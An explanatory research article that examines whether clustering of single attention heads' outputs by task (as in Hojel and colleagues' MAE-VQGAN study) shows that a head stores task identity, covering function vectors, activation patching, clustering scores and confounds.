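# Does clustering by task in a single attention head show that the head stores task identity?

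## What is a task vector, and what would it mean for a head to store task identity?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to do a task that it infers from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the text "arrive:depart, small:big, common:", a large language model can continue with "rare". The prompt doesn't mention opposites, but the model infers the rule from the two example pairs and applies it to a third word, the query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) collected more than 40 such tasks in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, including naming a country's capital, translating an English word into French, and making a singular noun plural.

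The same thing works with pictures. *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (2022) describes a prompt laid out as a grid. Each row holds an example image and its output, except the last, which holds a query image and a blank cell. For example, the top row of a 2x2 grid might show a photograph of a dog and the dog's white silhouette on black, and the bottom row a photograph of a horse and a blank cell. A model that can fill in missing parts of images should paint the horse's silhouette into the blank cell, with no additional training.

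In such a prompt, a network could represent both task identity and input semantics. Task identity is the input-to-output rule the prompt calls for, which is opposites in the word example and silhouettes in the image example. Input semantics is the content of the particular inputs, such as the dog, the horse or the meaning of "small". A task vector is an activation (a list of numbers the network computes as it runs) that makes the model do the task when a researcher takes it from a run with examples and inserts it into a run without them. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, found attention heads in an image model whose outputs fall into groups by task, and took the groups as a hint that task vectors exist there. The strength of that hint depends on what a head does and on what it would mean for a head to store a task.

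### Attention heads and the residual stream

Both kinds of model are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or small patches of an image, and carries one running vector for each token position from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Two parts of each layer add to it: a set of attention heads, which gather information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Todd and colleagues write the residual stream at the last position, after layer $\ell$, as

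$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward network and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the work of a head into three steps:

1. The head multiplies the residual vector $x_j$ at each position by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector $v_j$.
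2. It mixes the value vectors using attention weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ takes from position $j$.
3. It multiplies the mixture by a second matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

In the antonym prompt, a head at the final colon might put most of its attention on "depart" and "big". Its output would then be mostly a blend of what $W_V$ and $W_O$ extract from those two positions. That information might be about the antonym rule or only about the two words.

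A head's output is one term in a sum, so a researcher can delete it, swap it for another or add it to a different run without changing the other heads in the layer. A head can also write something that has no effect. Later layers read the residual stream through their own matrices, and each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the whole stream has hundreds or tens of thousands. Elhage and colleagues point out that components can easily write to completely separate subspaces and never interact. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, even if no later layer uses it.

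Only a head's weights carry over from one prompt to the next, so "the head stores the task" is shorthand for a claim about the head's output during a single run.

### From task vectors to function vectors

Ilharco and colleagues coined the term "task vector" for directions in the space of a model's weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, applied it to activations. Their running example is the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the right answer is "Yellow". They first replaced the query, "Corn", with a dummy word, "Plum", so that the saved vector could not contain anything about corn. They ran the model and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model again on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the residual stream at the arrow, in the same layer, with the saved vector.

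Across 18 simple tasks and several open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. With neither the examples nor the vector, the models reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another, and the model mostly did the inserted task. When the examples called for the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for "write in upper case", the model produced the upper-case letter 77% of the time. All of these tasks had one-token answers, and the experiment used the layer that worked best on a development set.

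The residual stream at that arrow is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote there, so the result locates the task at a position and a layer but doesn't show which heads supplied it.

Todd and colleagues, working at the same time, started from a similar observation. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter language model. The model then gave correct antonyms 24.3% of the time with no examples in the prompt. They wanted "causal features rather than just correlations", so they looked for the heads responsible. They searched only heads because heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and the rule has to get from the examples to the position where the model answers.

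### Activation patching and the average indirect effect

The search used activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with one from another run and watching how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. It starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved one. The experimenter compares the scores for "Paris" and "Rome", and repeats the process for every activation of interest. A shift towards "Paris" means that the overwritten activation carries some of the information that differs between the prompts. The comparison does not detect information the prompts share, for instance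 that both are English sentences about a landmark.

Patching an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if the model needs two heads to get the answer right, restoring only one of them doesn't restore the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it.

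Todd and colleagues patched from clean to corrupted, with one change: they inserted an average in place of a single saved activation. For each task $t$ they ran the model on 100 clean prompts with ten examples each and took the mean output of every head at the last token, $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. Their corrupted prompts paired each example input with a random output. On their poster Todd and colleagues show one that begins "bright:fragile, lost:narrow, fast:", where the target is still "slow". With the mean output of one head inserted into the run on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, the causal indirect effect of that head is

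$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$. To take invented numbers, if the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 once the mean antonym output of a head is in place, the effect for that prompt is 0.07. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these differences, first over the corrupted prompts of a task and then over the tasks:

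$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

The GPT-J experiments used 18 tasks and 25 corrupted prompts per task. The model has 448 heads, so a full sweep takes about 200,000 patched runs. This is one reason to look for signs of a task-carrying head that take less compute to measure. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a ranking of heads that needs no corrupted prompts and only one run per prompt. A score for how well a head's outputs group by task takes little compute for the same reason.

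The AIE has limits as a measure of whether a head carries the task. It averages over tasks, so it favours heads that help on many of them. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.36 on one task out of 18 and does nothing on the rest scores 0.02. Unlike Todd and colleagues, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) selects heads for each task separately. The AIE also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. GPT-J gets 39.1% of answers right on prompts with shuffled outputs, against 5.5% on prompts with no examples, so a shuffled prompt keeps a good deal of useful information, probably including what kind of word the answer should be. The AIE measures what a head adds beyond that. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the corruption method and the metric could lead to different conclusions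 about the same model.

Having ranked the heads, Todd and colleagues took a small set from the top (ten in GPT-J) and added up their mean outputs for a task. The sum is the function vector of that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Adding the vector to the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-J raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples, and from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts. Adding the plain average of the residual stream at the same layer raised accuracy to only 9.5% and 79.5%. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The antonym vector also worked in running text. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

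Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector does more than shift the model from one word to a related word, or raise the probability of a certain class of words. If adding a fixed vector $v$ to the representation of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then $2v = 0$, and the vector would have no effect. To test the word-class explanation, they built substitute vectors that matched the 100 words a function vector most strongly favours. For antonyms, the substitute scored 4.8% and the function vector 48.2%. For capital cities, the scores were 58.1% and 83.2%, so favouring the right sort of word accounts for much of the function vector's performance on that task. How much a function vector encodes the rule, rather than the kind of answer, seems to vary from task to task.

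Ablation is a cruder test than patching. The researcher removes a head's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset, then measures how much performance falls. A small fall does not prove that the head contributed little, because other heads sometimes compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation offset about 70% of the lost effect.

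### Four senses of "the head stores the task"

With these tools, "the head stores task identity" can mean at least four things, and a separate experiment bears on each.

Task identity is **readable** from a head if someone with access to the head's output can tell which task the prompt called for. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. In information theory, readability means that the mutual information between task and output, $I = H(\text{task}) - H(\text{task} \mid \text{output})$, is above zero, where $H$ measures uncertainty. With four equally frequent tasks, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and a head whose output always identifies the task carries both bits. Readability is a property of the activations and the set of prompts on which the researcher collected them, and it implies nothing about what the model does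 next. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that it is not obvious what one can infer from a successful probe.

The output is **invariant** if it stays much the same when the task stays the same and everything else changes, including the example words, the query and the layout of the prompt. Hendel and colleagues tested part of this for the residual stream. They made 50 task vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different examples and a different dummy query, and found that vectors of the same task lay closer together than vectors of different tasks. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors taken from prompts in one layout still worked in 20 others. This shows that a vector's effect is portable, but not that the heads produce the same vector in all of those layouts.

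The head's output is **used** if the model depends on it when doing the task normally. Ablating the head tests this, as does patching its output from a corrupted run into a clean one.

A head's output is **transferable** if inserting it into a run without examples makes the model do the task. Transferability is part of the definition of a task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed when performance with the vector is close to ordinary in-context performance and better than performance with no examples.

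Philosophers of mind also distinguish carrying information from representing something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the street layout and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses only the information about the streets, so on this account the map represents the streets and not the ink. Likewise, if the task can be read from a head but makes no difference to the answer, the head carries information about the task without representing it.

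A hypothetical model shows how a head can store task identity in one of the four senses but not in another. Suppose the model can do antonyms and translation, and four of its heads write some information about the task at the last position.

- Head A writes a clean mark, the same for every antonym prompt, into directions of the residual stream that no later layer reads.
- Head B writes its mark where later layers do read it, but they start the antonym rule only if a partner head has written its own mark as well.
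- Head C writes a mark that is enough to start the rule, and a backup head supplies an identical mark whenever C's is missing.
- Head D writes a mark that is enough to start the rule, but only when the example words are adjectives. On verbs its output looks like noise.

| Head | Readable by a probe | Invariant across inputs | Used (ablating this head alone hurts) | Transferable on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
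| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes, on adjectives | no | yes, on adjectives | yes |

If all the test prompts used adjectives, a plot of any of these heads' outputs would show two clear groups, one for antonyms and one for translation. This would be true even of head A, although deleting it would not change the model's answers.

Results from real models also give reason to distinguish the senses. The 2025 study that selected heads task by task found that function vectors and Hendel-style task vectors extract similar kinds of task representation, but it could not get function vectors to induce tasks without examples in Google's Gemma 3 models. This is a failure of transfer, but the heads may still matter to Gemma 3 when examples are present, since a sum of head outputs added at one place may lack something that the full prompt supplies,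 as with head B. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends function vector extraction from prompts with examples to arbitrary task prompts, which tests invariance more strictly than changing the example words does.

A vector that passes the transfer test may still not be an abstract label for the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says it is "poorly understood" how task vectors form and encode a task, and conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the transferred vector combines particular input-output pairs. It would carry the rule because the pairs exemplify it, but it could also carry some of their content.

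A head's outputs cluster by task when outputs from prompts of the same task lie closer together than outputs from different tasks. Researchers observe this by running the model and recording the head's outputs, without changing anything inside the model. Which of the four senses of storing task identity does clustering support: that the task is readable from the head, that the head's output is invariant to everything else in the prompt, that the model uses it, or that it transfers?

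## How was clustering by task found in single attention heads?

Hojel and colleagues found the clusters in MAE-VQGAN, the image-filling model that *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* introduced for grid prompts. *Enhancing Visual In-Context Learning by Multi-Faceted Fusion* (2026) still uses the model and lists several other works that build on it.

### The model and the four tasks

MAE-VQGAN joins two networks. One is a masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer trained to predict hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. The other is a VQGAN, which converts between pixels and a fixed list of visual tokens called a codebook. The MAE predicts a token for each hidden patch, and the VQGAN turns the predicted tokens into a picture.

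Each prompt is a 2x2 grid measuring 224 by 224 pixels in total. It is divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches, 49 in each cell. The transformer has 32 attention blocks with 16 heads each, 512 in all. The first 24 blocks form the encoder, which processes only the visible patches, those of the example input, the example output and the query. The last eight form the decoder, which also receives 49 placeholder tokens for the blank cell. Both parts also process a CLS token, which belongs to no patch, so each encoder head has outputs at 148 positions and each decoder head at 197.

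The model's ability to follow a grid prompt depends heavily on its training data. In *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, a version trained only on ImageNet photographs produced object masks that overlapped the true masks by 2–7%, while one trained on figures from computer vision papers reached 24–30%. Hojel and colleagues used a published version trained on both.

They studied four tasks, all built from the photographs in Pascal-5i, a dataset that comes with object masks:

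- **Segmentation:** the input is a photograph and the output is a mask of the object in the foreground.
- **Low-light enhancement:** the input is a photograph with its colour values halved, and the output is the original.
- **In-painting:** the input is a photograph with a black square over part of it, and the output is the original.
- **Colorization:** the input is a greyscale copy of a photograph, and the output is the original.

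Three of the tasks thus have the same kind of output, an ordinary colour photograph. Only the damage to the input distinguishes them.

To collect head outputs, Hojel and colleagues ran the model on 100 prompts and queries from the training part of Pascal-5i, with one example per prompt. They chose prompts on which the model did reasonably well. In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, they say they checked performance "across all tasks". This suggests that they used the same 100 sets of photographs for every task, though they don't say so explicitly. If so, the objects in the pictures were the same for all four tasks, so differences in objects could not produce clusters by task.

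Hojel and colleagues saved the output of every head at every position. The language-model studies looked only at the last token, but an image model of this kind has no equivalent position, because it processes all the patches at once, and any of them might carry information about the task. This left tens of thousands of combinations of head and position to examine, so the researchers wanted a measure they could compute quickly for all of them.

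### The variance-ratio score

Their measure rests on a simple idea: a task vector should change when the task changes and stay about the same when only the pictures change. Let $i = (l, m, k)$ stand for block $l$, head $m$ and token position $k$. The score at that place is

$$\rho_{token}(i) = \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}(h^i_{all}[e])}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{e=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}(h^i_{task_j}[e])}$$

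Here $h^i_{task_j}$ is the head output on prompts of task $j$, $h^i_{all}$ is the head output on the pooled prompts of all tasks, $[e]$ indexes the vector's $d$ elements, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The numerator is the sum of the elements' variances over all the prompts. The denominator is the same sum computed within each task, then averaged over the tasks.

In an invented example, suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 9 and 11 on two segmentation prompts and 1 and 3 on two colorization prompts. The variance within each task is 1 and the variance of all four numbers is 17, so the score is 17. If the head also gave 9 and 11 on the colorization prompts, both variances would be 1 and the score would be 1.

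The score does not depend on the length of the head's output vectors. If they were all a hundredth as long, the score would be the same, although the head's effect on later layers would probably change.

Hojel and colleagues combined the position scores into one number per head and drew a heat map of all the heads. Two stood out, head 3 in block 26 and head 3 in block 11, which they label (26,3) and (11,3). Block labels run up to 32 and head labels up to 16, so the numbering appears to start from 1. That would put (26,3) in the second block of the decoder and (11,3) in the middle of the encoder. For contrast, they also examined (27,5), a low-scoring decoder head one block after (26,3).

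Within one head, the score differed widely between positions, so a single number per head leaves out much of the variation. The score was fairly consistent within each quadrant of the grid, however. A head can evidently vary with the task much more at the patches of the query, for instance, than at those of the example.

### Do high-scoring heads group their outputs by task?

Hojel and colleagues then checked the ranking against two standard measures of clustering, with the task as the group label.

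The silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987, works point by point. Let $a$ be the mean distance from a point to the other members of its own group, and $b$ the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette of the point is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score of the whole set is the average over its points. It approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart, is near 0 when they overlap, and is negative when points lie closer to another group than to their own.

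The Davies-Bouldin score, from 1979, works group by group. For each pair of groups it adds the average distance of the members from their own centre, $\sigma_i + \sigma_j$, and divides the sum by the distance between the two centres, $d_{ij}$. Each group keeps its worst (highest) value, and the score is the average of these:

$$DB = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \neq i} \frac{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

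Lower is better, and there is no upper limit. The final paper gives results for six heads. The first version gives them for 11:

| Head | Part of the model | Chosen as | Variance-ratio score | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (26,3) | decoder | highest | 2.17 | 0.36 | 1.27 |
| (11,3) | encoder | second highest | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1.56 |
| (11,13) | encoder | third highest | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1.81 |
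| (22,3) | encoder | fourth highest | 0.94 | 0.20 | 2.68 |
| (32,6) | decoder | random | 0.33 | 0.08 | 2.97 |
| (4,3) | encoder | random | 0.23 | 0.07 | 4.11 |
| (18,16) | encoder | random | 0.13 | 0.04 | 4.33 |
| (11,14) | encoder | random | 0.12 | 0.04 | 5.39 |
| (27,5) | decoder | third lowest | 0.028 | -0.03 | 15.42 |
| (2,12) | encoder | second lowest | 0.026 | -0.03 | 13.60 |
| (2,16) | encoder | lowest | 0.022 | -0.05 | 21.83 |

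If all the tasks have a similar spread, head (26,3)'s Davies-Bouldin score of 1.27 means that the centre of a task is about 1.6 times that spread away from the centre of the task it is hardest to tell apart from. In head (2,16), the distance is about 0.09 times the spread, so the tasks overlap almost completely.

### A mismatch between the formula and the table

The scores in the table can't come from the formula as printed. When every task contributes the same number of prompts, the total variance equals the average variance within tasks plus the variance of the task averages. The numerator therefore includes the denominator, so the ratio can't fall below 1, apart from a tiny correction for sample size. But nine of the 11 heads score below 1, including the one with the third-highest score in the model.

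In the text, Hojel and colleagues describe the score differently, as "the ratio of inter-task to intra-task variance". That would be the variance of the task averages divided by the average variance within tasks, which can be zero or higher. In the invented example above, this ratio is 16, while the printed formula gives 17. The table most likely reports this second ratio, but that is an inference. Both versions of the paper print the same formula, and the supplement only adds a score for whole layers, which is the sum of the position scores. Hojel and colleagues have released their code, so rerunning it could show which ratio the table reports.

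If the inference is right, the scores can be converted into the share of the total variance in a head's output that the task accounts for. This share is $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of between-task to within-task variance. It is 68% for head (26,3), 52% for (11,3), between 11% and 25% for the four random heads, and 2–3% for the three lowest. These shares are approximate because the paper does not explain how it combines positions into a score for the head. If it averages the ratios over positions, the average share is at most the figure given here.

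Even in the best head, about a third of the variance comes from something other than the task, presumably the particular photographs. The output of the random heads also varies somewhat with the task, so the heads that stand out differ from them only in degree.

### How much the cluster scores add

The three columns of scores agree closely. Ordering the heads by silhouette instead of by variance ratio swaps just one neighbouring pair, (18,16) and (11,14). Hojel and colleagues take this agreement as support for their score, but it is weak support because all three measures compare the spread between tasks with the spread within tasks, for the same heads and tasks.

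An idealised case shows how much they overlap. Suppose that four groups have the same spread, lie at equal distances from one another, and occupy a space of many dimensions. Write $W$ for the variance within a group. Two outputs from the same task are then about $\sqrt{2W}$ apart, and two outputs from different tasks about $\sqrt{2W + \tfrac{8}{3}rW}$ apart. Putting these into the definition of the silhouette gives

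$$s \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{4}{3}r}}$$

so in this case the silhouette depends on the variance ratio and nothing else. With the scores from the table as $r$, the formula predicts silhouettes of 0.49 for (26,3), 0.36 for (11,3), 0.13 for (4,3) and 0.01 for (2,16). The reported values are 0.36, 0.27, 0.07 and -0.05. They are all somewhat lower, as one would expect when some tasks lie closer together than others, since the silhouette uses only the nearest other group. The rough match also fits the reading of the table as between-task over within-task variance. A good silhouette for a head that already has a high variance ratio is therefore close to a restatement of the same fact.

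The silhouettes also fit poorly with the claim by Hojel and colleagues that certain heads "can perfectly cluster the data by tasks". A silhouette of 0.36 means that an output of the best head is roughly 64% as far from outputs of its own task as from those of the nearest other task. The grouping is clear, but the score is well below the maximum of 1. "Perfectly" could still be right in a narrower sense, because groups can be wide without overlapping. A count of the outputs that fall in the wrong group would show whether they overlap, but the paper doesn't include one.

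### What the plots show

Hojel and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the outputs of heads (26,3), (11,3) and (27,5) in two dimensions, with each point coloured by task. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together when it flattens high-dimensional data, but it distorts larger distances. The points for head (26,3) form clear groups by task. The points for head (27,5) form many small clusters, each containing several tasks.

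Hojel and colleagues consider these small clusters "likely based on input semantics". In the first version of their paper, they "hypothesize" more specifically that the clusters follow the meaning of the prompt and query pair. If all the tasks did use the same sets of photographs, each small cluster could be a single set in its four versions. Head (27,5) would then respond to the pictures' content and hardly at all to the task.

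Research on related models makes this plausible. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) found that in a smaller masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, even individual patches separate by the class of object in the picture. Every head in that model, from the first layer on, attends over long distances, averaging about 80 to 120 pixels, so information from the whole image can reach every patch. But the study looked at patch representations at each layer, not the outputs of single heads, and the model wasn't following grid prompts.

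The evidence about head (27,5) itself is limited. The negative silhouette shows only that its outputs do not group by task. Hojel and colleagues do not report testing whether they group by content. This could easily be done by labelling the outputs by content and recomputing the silhouette, since Pascal-5i records the class of each object. Small clusters of near-identical pictures could also reflect layout or texture rather than meaning.

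It is also unclear what each point in these plots represents. Hojel and colleagues say that they "vertically stack the activations" of a head across token positions before applying t-SNE. This could mean that each prompt becomes one long vector, plotted as one point, or that each position in each prompt becomes its own point. In the second case, some of the small clusters might represent places in the grid, such as the top left corner of the query, and would contain all four tasks for that reason.

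### The caveat about colour, and later work

Hojel and colleagues warn that a high score need not indicate a task vector. For example, a head might track the range of colours in the image. Segmentation prompts contain a black-and-white mask where the other prompts contain colour photographs, so its output would vary between tasks and stay steady within them. The concern is realistic for this family of models, since *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) found that the encoder of a plain masked autoencoder groups image patches by texture and colour.

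For this reason, Hojel and colleagues use the score "mainly to build intuition" and as part of a simple baseline method. They identify task vectors by intervening on the model instead. The score has a larger role in an abstract on the conference website, where they describe first ranking activations by a relevance score and then searching the highest-ranked ones for task vectors.

There appears to be no published re-test of heads (26,3), (11,3) or (27,5) with other images, other tasks or labels for image content. The closest follow-up is *Vision-Language Models Create*, which studies models that take both images and text. It uses t-SNE to plot representations from prompts that give the same tasks either as text or as images. At the final token, the points group by task rather than by whether the examples were text or images. This is a harder test of invariance than changing the photographs.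 However, the plots show the whole representation at a middle layer and do not separate the contributions of individual heads.

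## What besides the task could produce the clusters, and how can an experiment tell?

A head's outputs cluster by task whenever the head responds to something that differs between tasks and stays steady within them. That could be the rule itself or a confound, meaning another feature of the prompts that varies with the rule. In the study by Hojel and colleagues, the objects in the pictures are probably not a confound, because the four tasks seem to share the same photographs. But the tasks still look different, because each one consists of repairing or producing a particular change in appearance.

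### Appearance in the image tasks

| Task | Example input and query | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | ordinary photograph | black-and-white mask |
| Low-light enhancement | photograph at half brightness | ordinary photograph |
| In-painting | photograph with a black square | ordinary photograph |
| Colorization | grey photograph | ordinary photograph |

The query alone is enough to identify the task, so a head's outputs could cluster perfectly by task even if the head took no information from the example pair, the part of the prompt that defines the task.

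An invented example shows how high such a head could score. Suppose a head outputs one number, the mean brightness of the query, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. For ordinary photographs, this number averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Low-light queries have half the brightness, so they average 0.225 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With equal numbers of segmentation and low-light prompts, each task average lies 0.1125 from the overall average, and

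$$\text{between-task variance} = 0.1125^2 \approx 0.0127$$

$$\text{mean within-task variance} = \frac{0.10^2 + 0.05^2}{2} = 0.00625$$

The ratio is about 2.03, close to the 2.17 of the best real head, (26,3). (The formula as Hojel and colleagues print it would give about 3.0.) But this head would give the same output for a dark photograph whether the task in the prompt was to brighten it or to produce a mask.

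The comparison slightly favours the brightness head, because the real heads' scores cover four tasks. Suppose segmentation, colorization and in-painting prompts all have ordinary brightness, ignoring the slight darkening from the black square. The between-task variance is then 0.0095, the mean within-task variance is 0.0081, and the brightness head scores 1.17. This is still higher than the second-best real head's score of 1.08, and several times the score of any random head. A real head also outputs many numbers. If one of them were colour saturation, which is zero for every grey picture, the colorization prompts would separate as well.

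The control for brightness is to give every task inputs of the same brightness, and the same goes for colour and blanked squares.

### Vocabulary, answers, labels and format in language tasks

Vocabulary could produce the clusters. Prompts about antonyms are full of adjectives, and prompts about capital cities are full of country names. A head that responds to the subject of the words would separate the two tasks without responding to either rule. An experiment can control for this by using the same inputs for both tasks. For example, "big" can be paired with "small" in an antonym prompt and "large" in a synonym prompt. Arithmetic allows the inputs to match exactly, since "add 3" and "add 5" can take the same numbers.

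In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) used two tasks, "next" and "previous", whose inputs and answers come from the same lists of weekdays, months, letters and numbers. In "next", Monday leads to Tuesday, and in "previous", Tuesday leads to Monday. The head outputs they studied grouped by list or presentation format rather than by task, and they conclude that the model has no stable representation of "next" or "previous". Alternatively, other tasks may form clusters partly because their vocabularies differ. The experiment can't settle this, because "next" and "previous" differ from relations such as antonymy in more than their vocabulary.

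**Answer type.** A head might respond to the kind of answer the examples contain, such as a French word or the name of a city. When researchers pass task vectors through a language model's final layer, the highest-scoring words are often possible answers to the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* explains this with a simplified linear model, in which half of a task vector is a blend of the example inputs and the other half is a blend of the example outputs. A blend of French words differs from a blend of city names, so such vectors would cluster by task even if they contained nothing about how inputs relate to outputs. Comparing tasks with the same kind of answer, such as antonyms and synonyms, removes this confound.

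**Label words.** In classification tasks, the answers come from a short list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separate two things a model must do with such a prompt: recognise which labels are on offer, and work out which texts go with which label. They scored each head by how much of its output lies in the subspace that the label words span,

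$$\left\| \mathrm{Proj}_{W_U^{\mathbb{Y}}}\, a \right\|_2$$

where $a$ is the head output and the columns of $W_U^{\mathbb{Y}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to score each label as its next word. The heads with the highest scores paid more attention than other heads to the labels in the examples. Outputs of this kind would differ between two datasets simply because the datasets use different labels.

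Yang and colleagues ran one control that scrambled the characters of the example texts but kept the labels, and another that replaced only the labels, using arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1. With ordinary prompts, deleting the top 3% of label heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. With arbitrary labels, deleting label heads had little effect. The rule for sorting reviews by sentiment is the same whatever the labels are, so these heads seem to depend more on the label words than on the rule.

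**Prompt format.** The same relation can appear as an open-ended or a multiple-choice question, and changing the format usually changes other things too. In the 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues, every multiple-choice version of a verbal task such as antonyms had a letter as its answer and included the correct word among its options. The open-ended versions had neither feature. If a head separates the two formats, any of these differences could be the reason.

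Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors from multiple-choice prompts form their own group because the answers are letters. They wrote multiple-choice prompts that call for the word itself instead of its letter. The vectors still formed their own group, so the letters were not the cause. Multiple-choice prompts also contain the answer, which could still be the cause.

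Prompts for the same task can also cluster because their templates share words that identify the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses eight templates for each of 12 tasks, in natural, symbolic and question styles. For the past tense, these include "The past tense of {X} is", "past_tense({X}) =" and "What is the past tense of {X}?". A head that responds to the word "past" would group these prompts together despite their different styles. Another of the templates, "Yesterday I {X}, so I", is a better control because it calls for the past tense without naming it.

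The clusters could reflect differences in difficulty between tasks, rather than anything in the content of the prompts. For example, the head might respond to how certain the model is of its answer. Brain imaging researchers face a similar problem when they use multivoxel pattern analysis, which looks for information in the pattern of activity across many small regions of the brain. If people apply one rule more slowly than another, a region may distinguish the rules only because it responds to the extra time. *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* (Woolgar, Golland and Bode, 2014) discusses how to handle such differences in reaction time. In a neural network, an experiment can control for difficulty by comparing prompts on which the model is equally accurate and confident.

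M. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, the neuroscientists who raised the problem, object to claims that a brain region "represents information X", but not to claims that it can predict a behaviour, as quoted in Discover Magazine's *fmri more voxels more problems*. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue more generally that being able to decode information from neural activity is not strong evidence that the activity represents that information.

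### The crossed design

Removing confounds one at a time is slow, and a fix for one may introduce another. A crossed design varies task, input content and format independently, so that every task appears with every set of inputs in every format. The output of a head can then be broken down as

$$h_{tcf} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_c + \phi_f + \text{interactions}$$

where $\mu$ is the average output, $\alpha_t$ is the part that depends on the task, $\beta_c$ the part that depends on the content, and $\phi_f$ the part that depends on the format. When each task has its own inputs and its own format, an experiment can measure only the sum of the three parts, and a large $\phi_f$ looks the same as a large $\alpha_t$.

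The interaction between task and input matters too. A head's output might mark the antonym task in one direction when the inputs are adjectives and in another when they are verbs. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that earlier work on task vectors and function vectors does not by itself distinguish a fixed task direction from a contrast that depends on the input. In a crossed design, the researcher can subtract the head's output for one task from its output for another on the same input, and check whether the difference points the same way for every input.

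Opiełka and colleagues (2025) call a representation $f$ of a prompt $x$ invariant if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every change $t$ that preserves the concept. An experiment can support invariance only for the changes it tests. For example, a head's output may stay the same when the prompt switches from English to French but change when the question switches from open-ended to multiple-choice.

Two further kinds of prompt help tell the explanations apart. In a conflict prompt, the examples and the query suggest different tasks. For instance, in "hot:cold, big:small, France:", the examples call for an opposite, but the query suggests a capital. A shuffled prompt reassigns the answers among the examples, which keeps the words and format but removes the rule.

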